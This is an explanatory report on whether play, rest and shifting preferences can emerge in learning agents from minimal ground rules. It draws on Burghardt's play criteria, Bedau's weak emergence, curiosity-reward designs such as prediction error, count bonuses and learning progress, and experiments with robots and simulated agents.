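# Can play and preferences emerge in learning agents from simple ground rules?

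## What play, preference and emergence mean for a learning agent

Learning agents are computer programs or robots that observe a world, act in it and usually learn from the results. Most have a task, such as winning a game or finding food in a simulated field. Engineers can also reward an agent for exploring, playing or resting. Researchers in artificial intelligence and in artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in systems people build, don't yet know whether such rewards are necessary. These behaviours, along with preferences that vary and change, may arise in an agent that starts with much less: one plain reward, a few bodily needs, selection over generations, or no task at all.

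In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) saw agents built on language models start stacking blocks in a simulated room without being asked. To decide whether this is emergent play, we need to know what makes behaviour play and what makes it emergent, rather than put there by the designers. These are separate questions, because designers can build play in by hand, and many things that emerge, such as traffic jams, are not play.

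### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent chooses its actions by a rule called a policy, which is usually learned. In *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, a survey of machines that select their own experience, Lopes and Montesano (2014) write the policy in the usual way, as the probability $\pi(s,a) = p(a \mid s)$ that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. If a loose block is in front of the agent and its gripper is empty, the policy might assign a probability of 0.7 to grasping the block, 0.2 to driving past it and 0.1 to staying still.

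After each action the agent gets a number, the reward. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that makes the discounted total of these numbers as large as possible:

$$J(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. Training adjusts the policy, often over millions of attempts, to increase this total. Because the total includes future rewards, an agent can learn actions that are rewarded only later. For example, it may stack blocks to reach a reward on a high shelf. The stacking is then instrumental, meaning that it helps the agent obtain something else.

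The formula stays the same wherever $r_t$ comes from. A task reward measures success at something outside the agent, such as reaching the shelf. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes from its own experience, such as the size of its error in predicting what it would see next. If the reward is this prediction error, the agent gets a high reward from a collapsing tower as long as it can't predict where the blocks will land.

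Psychologists faced a similar choice long before engineers did. For much of the twentieth century, most of them explained behaviour by rewards and punishments from the environment. *Play*, an encyclopedia entry (Schulz, 2025), recounts that rhesus monkeys explored puzzle boxes without being rewarded, which was hard to explain on this view. Some researchers responded by adding exploratory play to the list of primary drives, next to hunger and thirst. Programming an intrinsic reward into an agent is roughly the same approach. The alternative is to add no such drive and see whether exploration emerges anyway.

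Reward shapes an agent's policy during training. Once training ends, engineers can freeze the policy, and the agent will keep acting without reward. So an agent that gets no reward for stacking blocks now may be stacking them because of a reward it received during training.

### Five criteria for play

People easily recognise play in dogs and monkeys, mostly because these animals resemble people. Burghardt (2010), in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, drew up five criteria to help recognise it in turtles, fish and insects, where sympathy is a poor guide. A behaviour must meet all five, each in at least one respect, before an observer can confidently call it play.

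1. The behaviour is not fully functional in the form or context in which it appears. It has elements or targets that contribute nothing to current survival. A young Komodo dragon at the National Zoo in Washington would grab old shoes and drink cans and shake them as a dog shakes a slipper, and she did not try to eat them.
2. It is spontaneous, voluntary, intentional, pleasurable, rewarding, reinforcing or autotelic (done for its own sake). Any one of these is enough.
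3. It differs in form or timing from the serious version of the same behaviour. It may be incomplete, usually because the last step is missing, or exaggerated, awkward or early, or it may have an altered order or target. Female paper wasps have brief bouts of play fighting in the months before they compete for territory in earnest.
4. The animal repeats it, in a similar but not rigidly stereotyped form, during at least part of its life. An animal that paces the same line in its cage all day fails here.
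5. It starts when the animal is adequately fed, healthy and free from stress such as starvation or the threat of predators, and when no other strong drive, such as foraging or mating, competes with it. Mild stress, boredom included, may even help play along.

Burghardt also summarises these criteria in one sentence, defining play as repeated behaviour that is incompletely functional in its context or at the age when it occurs, and that an animal or person starts voluntarily in a relaxed or low-stress setting. He deliberately leaves pleasure and fun out of this short version because they are hard to establish in an animal such as a turtle. The omission makes the criteria usable for machines, since an observer can apply them to a record of behaviour without first deciding whether the agent enjoys anything.

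These criteria do not all apply equally well to learning agents, and the first problem is the word "reinforcing" in the second criterion. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the reward, so on a loose reading everything a trained agent does is reinforcing, and even a trained welding robot would meet the criterion. For agents, the part worth keeping is "done for its own sake", as opposed to instrumental, but it matters whose purposes we consider. Lopes and Montesano describe an approach to robotics in which the machine spends an early period learning for the sake of learning, to prepare it for a wide range of later problems. During that period, the activity serves no further purpose for the agent, but it does serve one for the designers. A kitten's play may similarly serve an evolutionary function while serving no further purpose for the kitten.

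The third criterion assumes that the activity has a serious version to compare with play. If an agent builds walls as part of its task, an observer can compare those walls with a tower it builds when it has no task. If the agent has never had a building task, an experimenter has to create the comparison. They could, for example, give a copy of the agent a building task and look for differences between how the two build.

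An agent with no body, no battery and no enemies meets the fifth criterion automatically, so meeting it is not evidence of anything. If the agent has a battery, the criterion becomes informative, because we can check whether the stacking stops when the charge runs low. In animals the link is well established. Schulz notes that hungry, stressed, sick or injured animals, including children, are much less likely to play. Burghardt's Surplus Resource Theory builds on this link and holds that play appears where resources exceed current needs. Reptiles mostly grow up without parents to feed and protect them, and their metabolic rate averages about a tenth of a typical mammal's, so they have little time or energy for behaviour without an immediate use.

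None of the five criteria requires play to be useful. Burghardt thinks that play arose many times in evolution and has no single function, and that in some cases it perhaps has none. At its simplest, it may grow out of boredom, immature behaviour or excess energy and have no lasting effect. On his account, only some play goes on to maintain an animal's abilities or help it reach developmental milestones. Schulz lists the related idea that play is a by-product of useful behaviour, as when dolphins that blow bubble nets to catch fish also blow bubbles when there are no fish. Play in an artificial agent might likewise be a by-product of something else the agent learned, and would still be play.

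### What play is not

Exploration is action that yields information about the world, whatever the motive. An agent that nudges each block once, records which ones are heavy and then ignores them has explored. Practice is repetition for the sake of a later performance, as when an agent preparing for a tower-building contest rebuilds one tower until it stops falling over. Random movement requires neither purpose nor skill. An untrained policy that picks its motor commands at random will eventually push one block on top of another. The best candidate for play is an agent that has no contest ahead of it and already knows what the blocks weigh, but still builds a tower, knocks it down, builds a crooked one, and then tries again with the biggest block at the top.

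Under these definitions, a single act can be both play and exploration. Eleven-month-old babies who have seen a toy apparently pass through a wall like to bang it, and those who have seen a toy apparently float like to drop it. Schulz reports this as play, but it is clearly exploration too. To tell whether an agent is only exploring, we can check what it does when it has nothing left to learn. An agent that only explores should lose interest in a block it can predict perfectly, while one that also plays may still build the crooked tower.

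Play is also hard to distinguish from practice. The idea that young animals play to rehearse adult skills goes back to Karl Groos in 1898, but direct evidence for it remains limited. For example, kittens that grew up without toys hunted as successfully as kittens that had them. So an observer cannot identify play by its later usefulness. Later usefulness doesn't rule out play either, because Burghardt's first criterion concerns only what the behaviour does in the context where it occurs. The block-stacker's towers are still play even if it later turns out to be good at building bridges.

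Rest needs the same kind of care, because inactivity looks the same from outside whatever its cause. An agent rests when it chooses to be inactive while it could act. A robot with its wheels against a wall is stuck, and a program waiting for its next input is idle. A policy that training has ruined, so that it outputs "stay still" in every state, is not resting either. The evidence for rest is that the agent has other actions available, stays still in some states (after long exertion, say) but not in others, and starts again on its own.

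### Preferences that change under a fixed rule

A preference is a stable disposition to choose one option over another when the agent is in a given state. Because the choice depends on that state, an agent with fixed programming can come to want different things at different times.

Take an agent that can either visit a charger or stack blocks, and let $e$ be the charge in its battery, from 0 for empty to 1 for full. A visit to the charger is worth $1 - e$ to this agent, so it is worth more when the battery is low. Stacking is always worth 0.4. At $e = 0.9$ charging is worth only 0.1, and an agent that takes the better option will stack blocks. At $e = 0.3$ charging is worth 0.7, and the same agent will leave the blocks and go to the charger. The preference reverses at $e = 0.6$, and the rule is the same on both sides of the reversal. A softer version of the rule gives probabilities instead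 of certainties:

$$p(\text{stack} \mid e) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-10\,(e - 0.6))}$$

This agent stacks about 95 per cent of the time at $e = 0.9$ and about 5 per cent of the time at $e = 0.3$. The constant 10 sets how sharply it switches. Animals that stop playing when hungry show the same pattern.

Learning can also change the rule itself. If further learning raises the worth of stacking from 0.4 to 0.7, the reversal point moves down to $e = 0.3$, and at half charge the agent now stacks instead of going to the charger. To tell a change in the rule from a change in state, an observer has to return the agent to the same state and offer the same choice again. If the agent chooses as before, only its state had changed.

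Memory complicates this because a policy can depend on the whole history of what the agent has seen and done, as Lopes and Montesano allow for exploration policies. If an agent keeps written notes, they record its history and become part of its state. An agent that gives up towers for another pastime after a week may therefore have the same policy as before, but more notes.

Varied choices alone don't show that an agent has preferences. An agent that chooses at random between a charger and blocks will vary its choices but prefer neither. An agent that always turns left will seem to prefer whatever is on the left, until someone swaps the two objects. Choices are therefore evidence of preference only if they persist when conditions change.

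### Emergence

People use "emergence" for almost anything unexpected, so a more precise definition is useful. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau starts from the vague idea that emergent phenomena are generated by underlying processes yet somehow autonomous from them. He then defines weak emergence for a system made of small parts, with a rule for how the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale fact about the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from that rule and the external conditions (such as the starting state), "but only by simulation", which means running the system step by step.

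His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive in the previous step. A living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of its neighbours were alive. Some starting patterns are easy to predict. For example, a block of four living cells never changes. But the R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, spreads irregularly, leaving debris and sending out small moving shapes. The rule and the starting pattern completely determine whether it will grow forever, but according to Bedau, the only known way to find out is to let the game run.

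Bedau's later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, places this idea between two others. Nominal emergence requires only that a whole have a property its parts cannot have. A circle qualifies because it has a shape and its points do not, but anyone who knows that the points all lie at the same distance from a centre can deduce the circle at once. Strong emergence requires a whole to have causal powers that nothing about its parts can explain. Bedau finds no role for it in current science, and the study of learning agents does not need it.

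Critics have objected that weak emergence describes only the limits of what people can work out, and nothing about the world. *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, a paper that tries to repair the idea, attributes this objection to Wilson (2013). Bedau holds that even a being with unlimited calculating speed would still have to simulate, only faster. That seems right, but weak emergence is still hard to establish in practice, because one has to show that no short cut exists, and failing to find one does not show that.

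The definition also allows some facts about a learning agent's behaviour to be weakly emergent when others about the same behaviour are not. If designers reward an agent for every stacked block, anyone can predict without a simulation that a competent agent will stack blocks. Whether it will first drag the long blocks to the bottom may be discoverable only by running the simulation. So a behaviour that designers chose to reward can have weakly emergent details, though many of them will be uninteresting.

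A second approach includes the observer in the definition of emergence. *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, 1999) proposed a test with three conditions, modelled loosely on Turing's test for intelligence. First, the designer describes local interactions between components in one language (design). Second, an observer who fully knows the design describes the running system's behaviour in another language (observation). Third, the causal link between the interactions and the behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised (surprise). Because people are easy to astonish, the test depends on how hard it is to close the gap between the two descriptions, not on a moment's astonishment.

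Ronald and colleagues try the test on four cases. Simulated wasps that place bricks according to a lookup table build nests much like those of real wasps, and pass. Langton's ant also passes. It walks over a grid of black and white cells, repainting each cell it lands on and turning left or right according to the colour, and eventually lays a regular "highway" in one direction indefinitely. A robot with one routine for avoiding obstacles and another for seeking walls follows walls, but it fails because anyone who knows the two routines can predict this. The fourth case is a problem for the test because it shows that the result can change while the simulation stays the same. Simulated birds that avoid collisions, match their neighbours' heading and stay close together form flocks, which part around an obstacle and reunite. In 1987 this was a clear case of emergence. By the time of the test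 the technique was common in computer graphics, and Ronald and colleagues concede that one could then say it fails.

Ronald and colleagues accept that their test depends on the observer's sophistication. Bedau leaves observer surprise out of his classification because it is subjective, which seems the better choice here. If the block-stacker's play counted as emergent only until someone explained it well, the verdict would depend more on the state of the literature than on the agent. One remedy, which Ronald and colleagues take from other work on emergence, is for researchers to write down what they expect before they run the system. That at least stops people from claiming surprise after the fact.

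The wall-following robot suggests a sturdier test than surprise. Its builder, Luc Steels, called the behaviour emergent because neither routine senses or uses the robot's distance from the wall as a category of its own. Anyone can check this by reading the design, whether or not the behaviour surprises them. The check matters most for systems that learn or evolve. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) applied the 1999 test to robots whose controllers had evolved. The robots passed, but they noted in passing that the fitness function, the score by which the evolutionary program selects robots, usually describes the high-level behaviour already. They imagine a robot that has evolved to clear rubbish from office floors and collects 72 per cent of it along strange paths that its engineer cannot explain. The paths may well be emergent, but the collecting was specified in advance.

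In learning agents, emergence is best understood as the appearance of organised behaviour that the ground rules neither name nor directly reward. The ground rules are everything the designers fix in advance: the objective, the learning method, the world, the body, the starting data and any instructions. Under this definition, behaviour can still count as emergent after it has been fully explained. The definition also allows practical tests, such as removing one part of the ground rules at a time to see whether the behaviour persists.

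### From direct design to minimal ground rules

Whether a behaviour is in the ground rules is often a matter of degree, so it makes sense to order agents by how much of their behaviour the objective specifies.

| What the designers specify | The agent in the room of blocks | What could still emerge |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour itself | gets a point for every stacked block | only the manner of stacking |
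| A general drive | gets a reward for surprise, novelty or learning | stacking as such; the pull towards new experience is built in |
| Only a task | gets a reward for finding food or winning a game | stacking and curiosity, as means to the reward or as side effects |
| Only survival or bodily balance | has to keep its energy within bounds, or leaves copies if it survives | any activity beyond staying alive, and preferences that shift with need |
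| No objective at run time | runs on a large trained model, with or without a written character | activity that nobody requested, unless the model's training or the text supplied it |

With each row down to the fourth, the objective specifies less of what the agent should do, so a tower of blocks becomes more interesting. The last row breaks this pattern because, although its objective specifies the least, its other ground rules may be the most extensive. A large language model has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and then trained further by the company that made it. Cloos and colleagues, for example, gave their agents no reward on the island, but their main experiment included a text describing the agent as curious and easily bored.

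The environment also helps explain what an agent does. In a room that contains only a dozen graspable blocks, almost any agent that moves things around is likely to stack them, whatever its reward. If the agent in the fourth row, which began with a battery and no knowledge of people, built a tower, the behavior would still be hard to trace to anything its designers wrote down. The same tower built by the agent in the fifth row could easily have come from its training text, since such models learn from text in which descriptions of children playing with blocks are common.

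## The case for designing curiosity into the agent

An engineer who wants an agent to explore can reward it for exploring. People who favour this approach argue that an agent with only a task reward would rarely find anything to play with, because most of what it tried would earn no reward and so teach it nothing. The agent therefore needs a general drive towards new or learnable experience. The engineer doesn't have to specify any games, because the games that appear will depend on the agent's body, its surroundings and what it has already learned.

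### Why a task reward may be too rare

The argument is strongest where rewards are hard to find. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, imagines a baby of eight or nine months who has seen a box of sweets on top of kitchen furniture. The baby cannot stand, crawls badly and treats chairs as obstacles. He could get nearer to the sweets by crawling over and stretching out an arm, but he would never reach them. Oudeyer calls a reward for getting nearer deceptive, because it strengthens behaviour that leads away from the solution. The baby does better to forget the sweets and play for a few months. By then he can walk, push chairs around and climb on them, so he has a few obvious ways to reach the box.

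Oudeyer draws the same lesson from a robot experiment he ran with Forestier and Mollard in 2017. A humanoid robot could reach two joysticks. A joystick moved a toy crane, and the crane could push a ball that lay beyond the robot's reach. If an engineer rewarded the robot in proportion to the ball's speed, almost every sequence of motor commands would fail to move the ball and earn zero. Reinforcement learning can improve a policy only once some attempts earn more than others, and random attempts would take prohibitively long to produce the first useful reward.

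The robot in the experiment set its own goals instead, such as moving its hand to the left or pushing a joystick along a path, and it spent its time on the goals where it was improving most. It began with its hand, accidentally knocked a joystick, and practised with it, which led it to discover the crane and then the ball. Within a few hours it could move the ball, although nobody had marked the ball as more important than anything else in the room.

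Engineers could also help such a robot with hand-designed rewards, one for touching the joystick, another for moving the crane and so on. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) argue that this is impractical for the thousands of tasks a robot might face in its lifetime, and that people often misjudge which tasks will be easy for a machine.

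This argument shows only that random search fails when rewards are rare. An agent without a curiosity reward doesn't have to search at random, and it may learn to explore because exploring helps it do its task.

### Rewards for error, novelty and progress

Curiosity rewards differ in what they measure. The simplest is the agent's prediction error. Alongside its policy, the agent trains a model $f$ that predicts the next state from the present state and action, and its reward is the squared difference between the prediction and what happened:

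$$r_t^{\text{error}} = \lVert f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

A count bonus needs no predictions. The agent counts its visits to each state, $N(s)$, and gets a reward that shrinks as the count grows:

$$r_t^{\text{count}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s_t)}}$$

The first visit to a state earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1.

Learning progress compares the agent's error now with its error at the same activity some time ago:

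$$r_t^{\text{progress}} = e_{\text{earlier}} - e_{\text{now}}$$

An agent with this reward gains nothing from surprise as such. It gains only when its surprise shrinks.

The choice of reward matters when the world contains things that the agent cannot learn. Take an agent with three activities. It can flip a light switch, which it has mastered, so its error is always 0. It can roll a ball down a bumpy ramp, where its error is 1.0 on the first try, 0.5 on the second, 0.25 on the third, and so on. Or it can watch static on a screen, where nobody can predict the next picture and its error is always 0.8. The agent tries everything once and then keeps choosing whatever last paid the most. (With the progress reward it tries everything twice, because it needs two errors to compare.)

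| Tries at the ball so far | Latest error (switch, ball, static) | Choice under the error reward | Latest progress (switch, ball, static) | Choice under the progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1.0, 0.8 | ball | not yet measured | tries everything again |
| 2 | 0, 0.5, 0.8 | static | 0, 0.5, 0 | ball |
| 3 | 0, 0.25, 0.8 | static | 0, 0.25, 0 | ball |
| 4 | 0, 0.125, 0.8 | static | 0, 0.125, 0 | ball |

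With the error reward, the agent rolls the ball once more and then watches the static indefinitely, because the static still yields 0.8 and another roll would yield only 0.5. It never reaches the lower rows of the table, so the ball stays half learned. With the progress reward, the agent gains nothing from the static and keeps rolling the ball.

Adding a fourth activity, stacking wobbly blocks, shows how the agent's preference can change. Its error on the blocks falls by 0.1 on every try. At first the ball offers more progress, but after the fifth roll its latest progress is only 0.0625, so the agent switches to the blocks without anyone changing its reward rule or telling it to stop. Oudeyer describes a similar learner that skips what is trivial or hopeless, takes up the activity where it improves fastest, and moves to the next best when improvement levels off.

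An agent with a count bonus rotates through all the activities if each one counts as one state, because the least-visited activity always gives the largest bonus. After 300 tries at the original three, it has spent 100 on the static and 100 on a switch it already understood, so it has wasted two thirds of its time. The agent does worse if every picture on the screen counts as a separate state. No picture of static ever recurs, so each one gets the full bonus of 1, and the agent watches static again.

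Static is the clearest example of this problem, but ordinary physical events can cause it too. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that a robot rewarded for its prediction errors might run into a wall over and over, because the bounce depends on details of its body and the wall that it cannot sense. The bounce is therefore as unpredictable to the robot as static, and the collisions are considerably more dangerous.

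Learning progress is hard to measure in practice. Errors fluctuate, so if the error on static happens to fall from 0.9 to 0.7, the agent appears to have made progress of 0.2. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore averaged about 25 successive errors and compared averages 15 predictions apart. A worse problem arises when the agent changes activity. If it turns from the static to the light switch, its error falls from 0.8 to 0 even though it has learned nothing. Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, avoids this by sorting experience into regions and comparing errors only within a region. The robot starts with a single region and splits any region that holds too many examples in two, so it learns which experiences to group as the same kind of activity.

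### Early experiments with curious agents

In the Playground Experiment, Oudeyer and colleagues put this algorithm into AIBO, Sony's robot dog, and placed it on a baby's play mat with one object suitable for biting and another for bashing. The robot could turn its head, bite or bash, with adjustable settings for each movement. It had three yes-or-no sensors: one for whether an object was in view, one for whether something was in its mouth, and one for whether something was swinging in front of it. It started with no information about how its movements and sensors were related. About once a second, it chose the action with the highest expected learning progress.

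In the run described in detail, the robot first acted at random and then spent a while only moving its head. Next it bit in all directions, mostly at nothing, and bashed without looking at what it was hitting. It then looked around one of the objects for some time. After that it started biting the object it could bite, and later it started bashing the one it could bash.

A run on the physical robot took most of a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand of its actions, trained a model of the play mat on them, and ran the algorithm 200 times in simulation. The robot went through a period of successful biting in every run and of successful bashing in 78 per cent. The full sequence, in which looking comes first and clumsy biting and bashing come before the successful kind, appeared in 34 per cent. That is a high share given how many orders were possible, but most runs still deviated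 from the sequence somewhere. The researchers compare this variation to that among infants, some of whom crawl before they can sit while others sit first.

*Discovering communication* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2006) extended the idea to sounds by placing a learning robot among objects that communicated and objects that did not. In Oudeyer's later account of these experiments, a second robot imitated the learner whenever the learner looked at it and made a noise. The learner typically explored its toys first and later began making noises at the other robot, without any reward for communicating.

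The play mat was a small environment, and everything on it came to rest before the robot's next action. *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) instead used a simulated room, ten metres square, with realistic physics and one or two objects such as cones and cylinders. The agent saw the room through a camera and could push any object in view within two metres. One neural network, the world-model, learned to infer an action from the images before and after it. A second network, the self-model, learned to predict the world-model's errors. The agent then favoured actions for which the self-model predicted large errors. "Self-aware" in the title refers to the self-model and does not imply consciousness.

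At first the agent mostly moved around, and its errors fell as it learned how its own movements changed the view. The errors rose again when it started approaching objects, which were harder to predict. By the end, it had an object in view and within reach in 61.1 per cent of frames. A version that trained the same world-model but acted at random did so in 0.4 per cent. Haber and colleagues also tested a version that kept the drive to seek errors but had the visual layers of its world-model frozen at random values, and it still reached 47.9 per cent. So most of the attraction to objects seems to come from the pursuit of error, and a smaller part from trained vision.

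In a room with two objects, the agent also brought them together and acted on both when its self-model predicted 40 steps ahead, but not when it predicted only five. The reward was the same in both cases, so how far ahead the agent predicts can determine which kinds of play a reward produces.

An agent with this reward would have got stuck in the playroom with the static. Haber and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe how it could arise in their own room. If the agent presses an object straight into the floor, the object doesn't move, so the agent cannot work out the force from the images. An agent seeking error could press things into the floor forever. The 61.1 per cent figure counts only how often an object was close enough to push, so it may include some of this pressing and cannot show that the agent met Burghardt's criteria for play.

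Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, a study from Google's laboratory DeepMind, followed what curious agents did over a long course of training. They simulated a robot arm with two cubes and a humanoid robot, and trained each for 100,000 episodes of at most 20 seconds. The reward was again prediction error, in a form that stays below 1:

$$r_t = \tanh\left(10\,\lVert f(s_t,a_t) - s_{t+1}\rVert^2\right)$$

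In the reported run, the arm soon began pushing the cubes around and up the sloping walls of the bin. By about episode 15,000 it favoured the red cube over the blue one, and by 25,000 it could lift a cube without using the walls. Around 40,000 it was carrying objects out of the workspace. At about 70,000 it was balancing a cube on its edges and corners, and after 80,000 it began moving both cubes at once. The humanoid learned to balance on one foot, sit down and catch itself when falling backwards.

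These behaviours also disappeared. Groth and colleagues explain that an arm that keeps lifting the red cube gets less reward for it as its predictions improve. Training then favours a variation that brings more reward, and the new behaviour overwrites the old one in the same network. The researchers saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes and tested each copy 20 times on reaching and lifting. The copies performed very differently on the same tests, so the policy itself had changed, not just the arm's situation.

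Groth and colleagues gave a new agent the task of lifting the red cube. Five saved copies, chosen at random from episodes 10,000 to 20,000 or from 20,000 to 30,000, helped it about as much as extra rewards that engineers had designed for the task. This supports the point about the baby and the sweets, because the arm learned skills without any task, and those skills later helped with one.

The arm preferred the red cube, although nothing in the reward distinguishes red from blue. Groth and colleagues suspect that it stayed with the red cube because it had discovered how to lift that cube, and lifting added height as a new direction in which its predictions could be wrong. But this is one run, and they do not report swapping the cubes to see whether the arm would follow the colour or the position.

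Along with curiosity, a stopping rule shaped these robots' behavior. The simulation ended whenever the humanoid's hips tilted more than 15 degrees from upright. No step could earn a negative reward, so a robot that stayed up longer could collect more. This gave the humanoid a reason to balance that had little to do with curiosity about standing, and it spent roughly its first 2,000 episodes learning to do so.

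### Curious agents beside children and adults

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people in the same world, which none of the experiments above did. The world was Crafter, a simple game like Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools, eat, drink and fight. Twenty-six children, aged 8 to 12, and 24 adults played for up to 20 minutes. They were told what the buttons did but not what to aim for. One kind of agent learned from a curiosity reward for moving from familiar into novel territory, and another from a curiosity reward for visiting a wide variety of states. A third kind learned from a task reward for staying healthy and for each new achievement in the game, such as making a pickaxe.

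Adults explored better than the curious agents on all five of the study's scores, and the agents with the task reward did so on most of them. These results count against the view that curiosity must come from a special reward, but less than they seem to. The task reward rewarded the same achievements that most of the scores counted, and Lidayan and colleagues included it as a best case. The comparison with people is also uneven. Most of the children and about half of the adults had played Minecraft before, whereas the agents started from scratch and needed over a hundred times as much play to reach similar scores.

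Lidayan and colleagues also found that good exploration in people correlated with the variety of states a player visited and with empowerment, a measure of how much a player's actions affect what happens next. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily, so they suggest rewarding variety early and empowerment later. Information gain did not correlate with good exploration. However, they calculated it from counts of how often a player had tried each action in each state, so a player could score highly by pressing every button everywhere, even where most buttons did nothing. The result therefore counts more against seeking simple novelty than against seeking knowledge.

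With so few players, these correlations are suggestive at best. The same is true of a finding about goals. Among the ten children whose self-talk was frequent enough to analyse, those who more often named a goal ("I need meat!") also achieved more in the game, with a correlation of 0.8. This fits Oudeyer's emphasis on goals that learners set themselves.

The agents rewarded for visiting varied states ended up with less variety than the other trained agents, a result that concerns training more than curiosity. So when a curious agent explores poorly, its designers may have chosen the wrong reward, or training may have failed to maximise the right one.

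### An alarm and a display

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, separate these explanations by asking what an agent would do if it maximised its reward perfectly. Their October 2026 preprint describes a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. When the machine starts, the agent must choose one of two permanent modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes dark. In play mode, the machine doesn't reveal this, but the display stays on and shows a coloured digit. The agent sets the digit by choosing which button to press, and the colour is random each time. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it has nothing to learn from it. It can observe the alarm in either mode.

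Viteri and colleagues judge which choice is better exploration by whether each of two agents could imitate the record the other would collect. Inspection is strictly better on this test. An agent that inspected can imitate the other's record by working out the digits from the known rule and picking the colours at random. An agent that chose the display can only guess what the inspection would have revealed, because the alarm may still ring later, however long it has been silent.

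Several curiosity rewards still favour the display. A count bonus does so whenever the agent adds up its rewards over at least 64 steps. In the version used here, the bonus for an observation is $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is how often the agent has already made that observation. After an inspection, the agent observes almost nothing but the same zero, so its bonus shrinks and totals about 20 over 100 observations. With the display on, it sees several different labels and can collect about 30. A reward for surprise also favours the display, because the random colours stay unpredictable even to an agent that knows the rule generating them. A reward for empowerment does too, because the buttons still control the digit.

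Rewarding information gain, meaning how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about the world, works much better. An agent with this reward prefers to inspect the machine over any finite period, and also over an unlimited one if later rewards count even slightly less than earlier ones. If all rewards count equally forever, the agent no longer prefers to inspect. It starts with two bits of uncertainty about when, if ever, the alarm will ring, and by watching forever it gains those two bits on average whether or not it inspects.

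Viteri and colleagues trained no agents on the alarm, and one deliberately simple machine doesn't show how often these failures occur in practice. But poor training isn't always the cause, since better algorithms would only make an agent with a count bonus choose the display more reliably. Their preprint also includes a score that always rises when exploration improves by their test, but no general method can compute it.

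An agent that only explores should lose interest in whatever it can already predict. An agent with the progress reward does this, leaving the ball alone once it has learned how the ball rolls. The agent at the display keeps pressing buttons after it has nothing left to learn from them, which wastes a chance to explore but looks more like play. So a designer who changes a drive to help an agent learn more may also make the agent less likely to play.

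### Does play under a designed drive emerge?

Oudeyer argues that play and preferences can emerge from simple ground rules. Nobody programmed the Playground robot to bite one toy, bash another or make noises at its companion. On his account, these activities and their order arose from the interaction of curiosity, learning, the body and the environment. He also points out that the same algorithm with the same settings usually produces similar stages, but sometimes reverses them or produces something quite different. A fixed timetable of development could not easily produce this mixture of regularity and variety.

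The opposite answer starts from what the designers supplied: built-in movements for biting and bashing, an object suited to each, and a sensor that responded to each. The robot could do little else on the mat. Even the order of the stages was partly predictable from the design. Turning the head had two adjustable settings, biting had three and bashing had four, and the robot usually took up biting before bashing, as one would expect if activities with fewer settings are easier to learn. Above all, the designers had decided that the robot would seek out things to learn. On this view, its curiosity is no more emergent than appetite would be in a robot rewarded for eating.

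If emergent behaviour is behaviour that the ground rules neither name nor directly reward, the sceptic is right about biting, which was one of the robot's built-in movements. Lifting is a better candidate, because Groth and colleagues gave their arm only commands for its joints and fingers, and no reward for lifting. Curiosity itself does not qualify, and neither does the fact that the agent's preferences change. Oudeyer and colleagues call their algorithm adaptive because an activity stops being attractive once the robot has learned it. This reward ensures that the agent will move on but does not specify which activity it will turn to next.

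Oudeyer might reply that curiosity can itself evolve. He cites simulations by Singh and colleagues (2010) in which selection for reproductive success in changing environments produced intrinsic rewards. Curiosity would then emerge in the evolving population but be part of the ground rules for each individual. But this is a reason to let selection find the drive, and designers who write it in by hand cannot claim that it emerged.

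It is also unclear whether agents need a designed drive. Haber and colleagues' agent was near an object in 61.1 per cent of frames with the drive and 0.4 per cent without it, but the version without it acted at random. A fairer comparison would use an agent that can learn equally well but has a different objective. The closest comparison in this report is the Crafter study by Lidayan and colleagues, where agents with a task reward mostly explored better than the curious ones.

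## The case that ordinary reward is enough

A squirrel that cares only about food has a reason to investigate an unfamiliar tree, because it may have more nuts than the familiar one. By the same reasoning, people who think ordinary reward is enough expect an artificial agent with a task reward to explore whenever exploring leads to more reward, without its designers having to add curiosity. This explains exploration quite well, but play is harder to explain this way because, by Burghardt's first criterion, it includes activity that contributes nothing in the context where it occurs.

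### One reward, many abilities

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward in some environment. They gave the example of a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To get it, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to bury them, remember the locations and mislead other squirrels about them. None of these abilities needs a separate reward. The choice of reward may not matter much if the world is complex enough. An agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects might learn to study the tides, drive vehicles or persuade people to help.

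"Reward is Enough" doesn't include play among the abilities it discusses, but its section on perception gives an example of exploration, hitting a nut with a rock to see if it will break. The paper also notes that gathering information uses resources, such as the energy it takes to turn one's head and check for a predator. An agent that maximises reward should therefore gather information only when the benefit justifies the effort.

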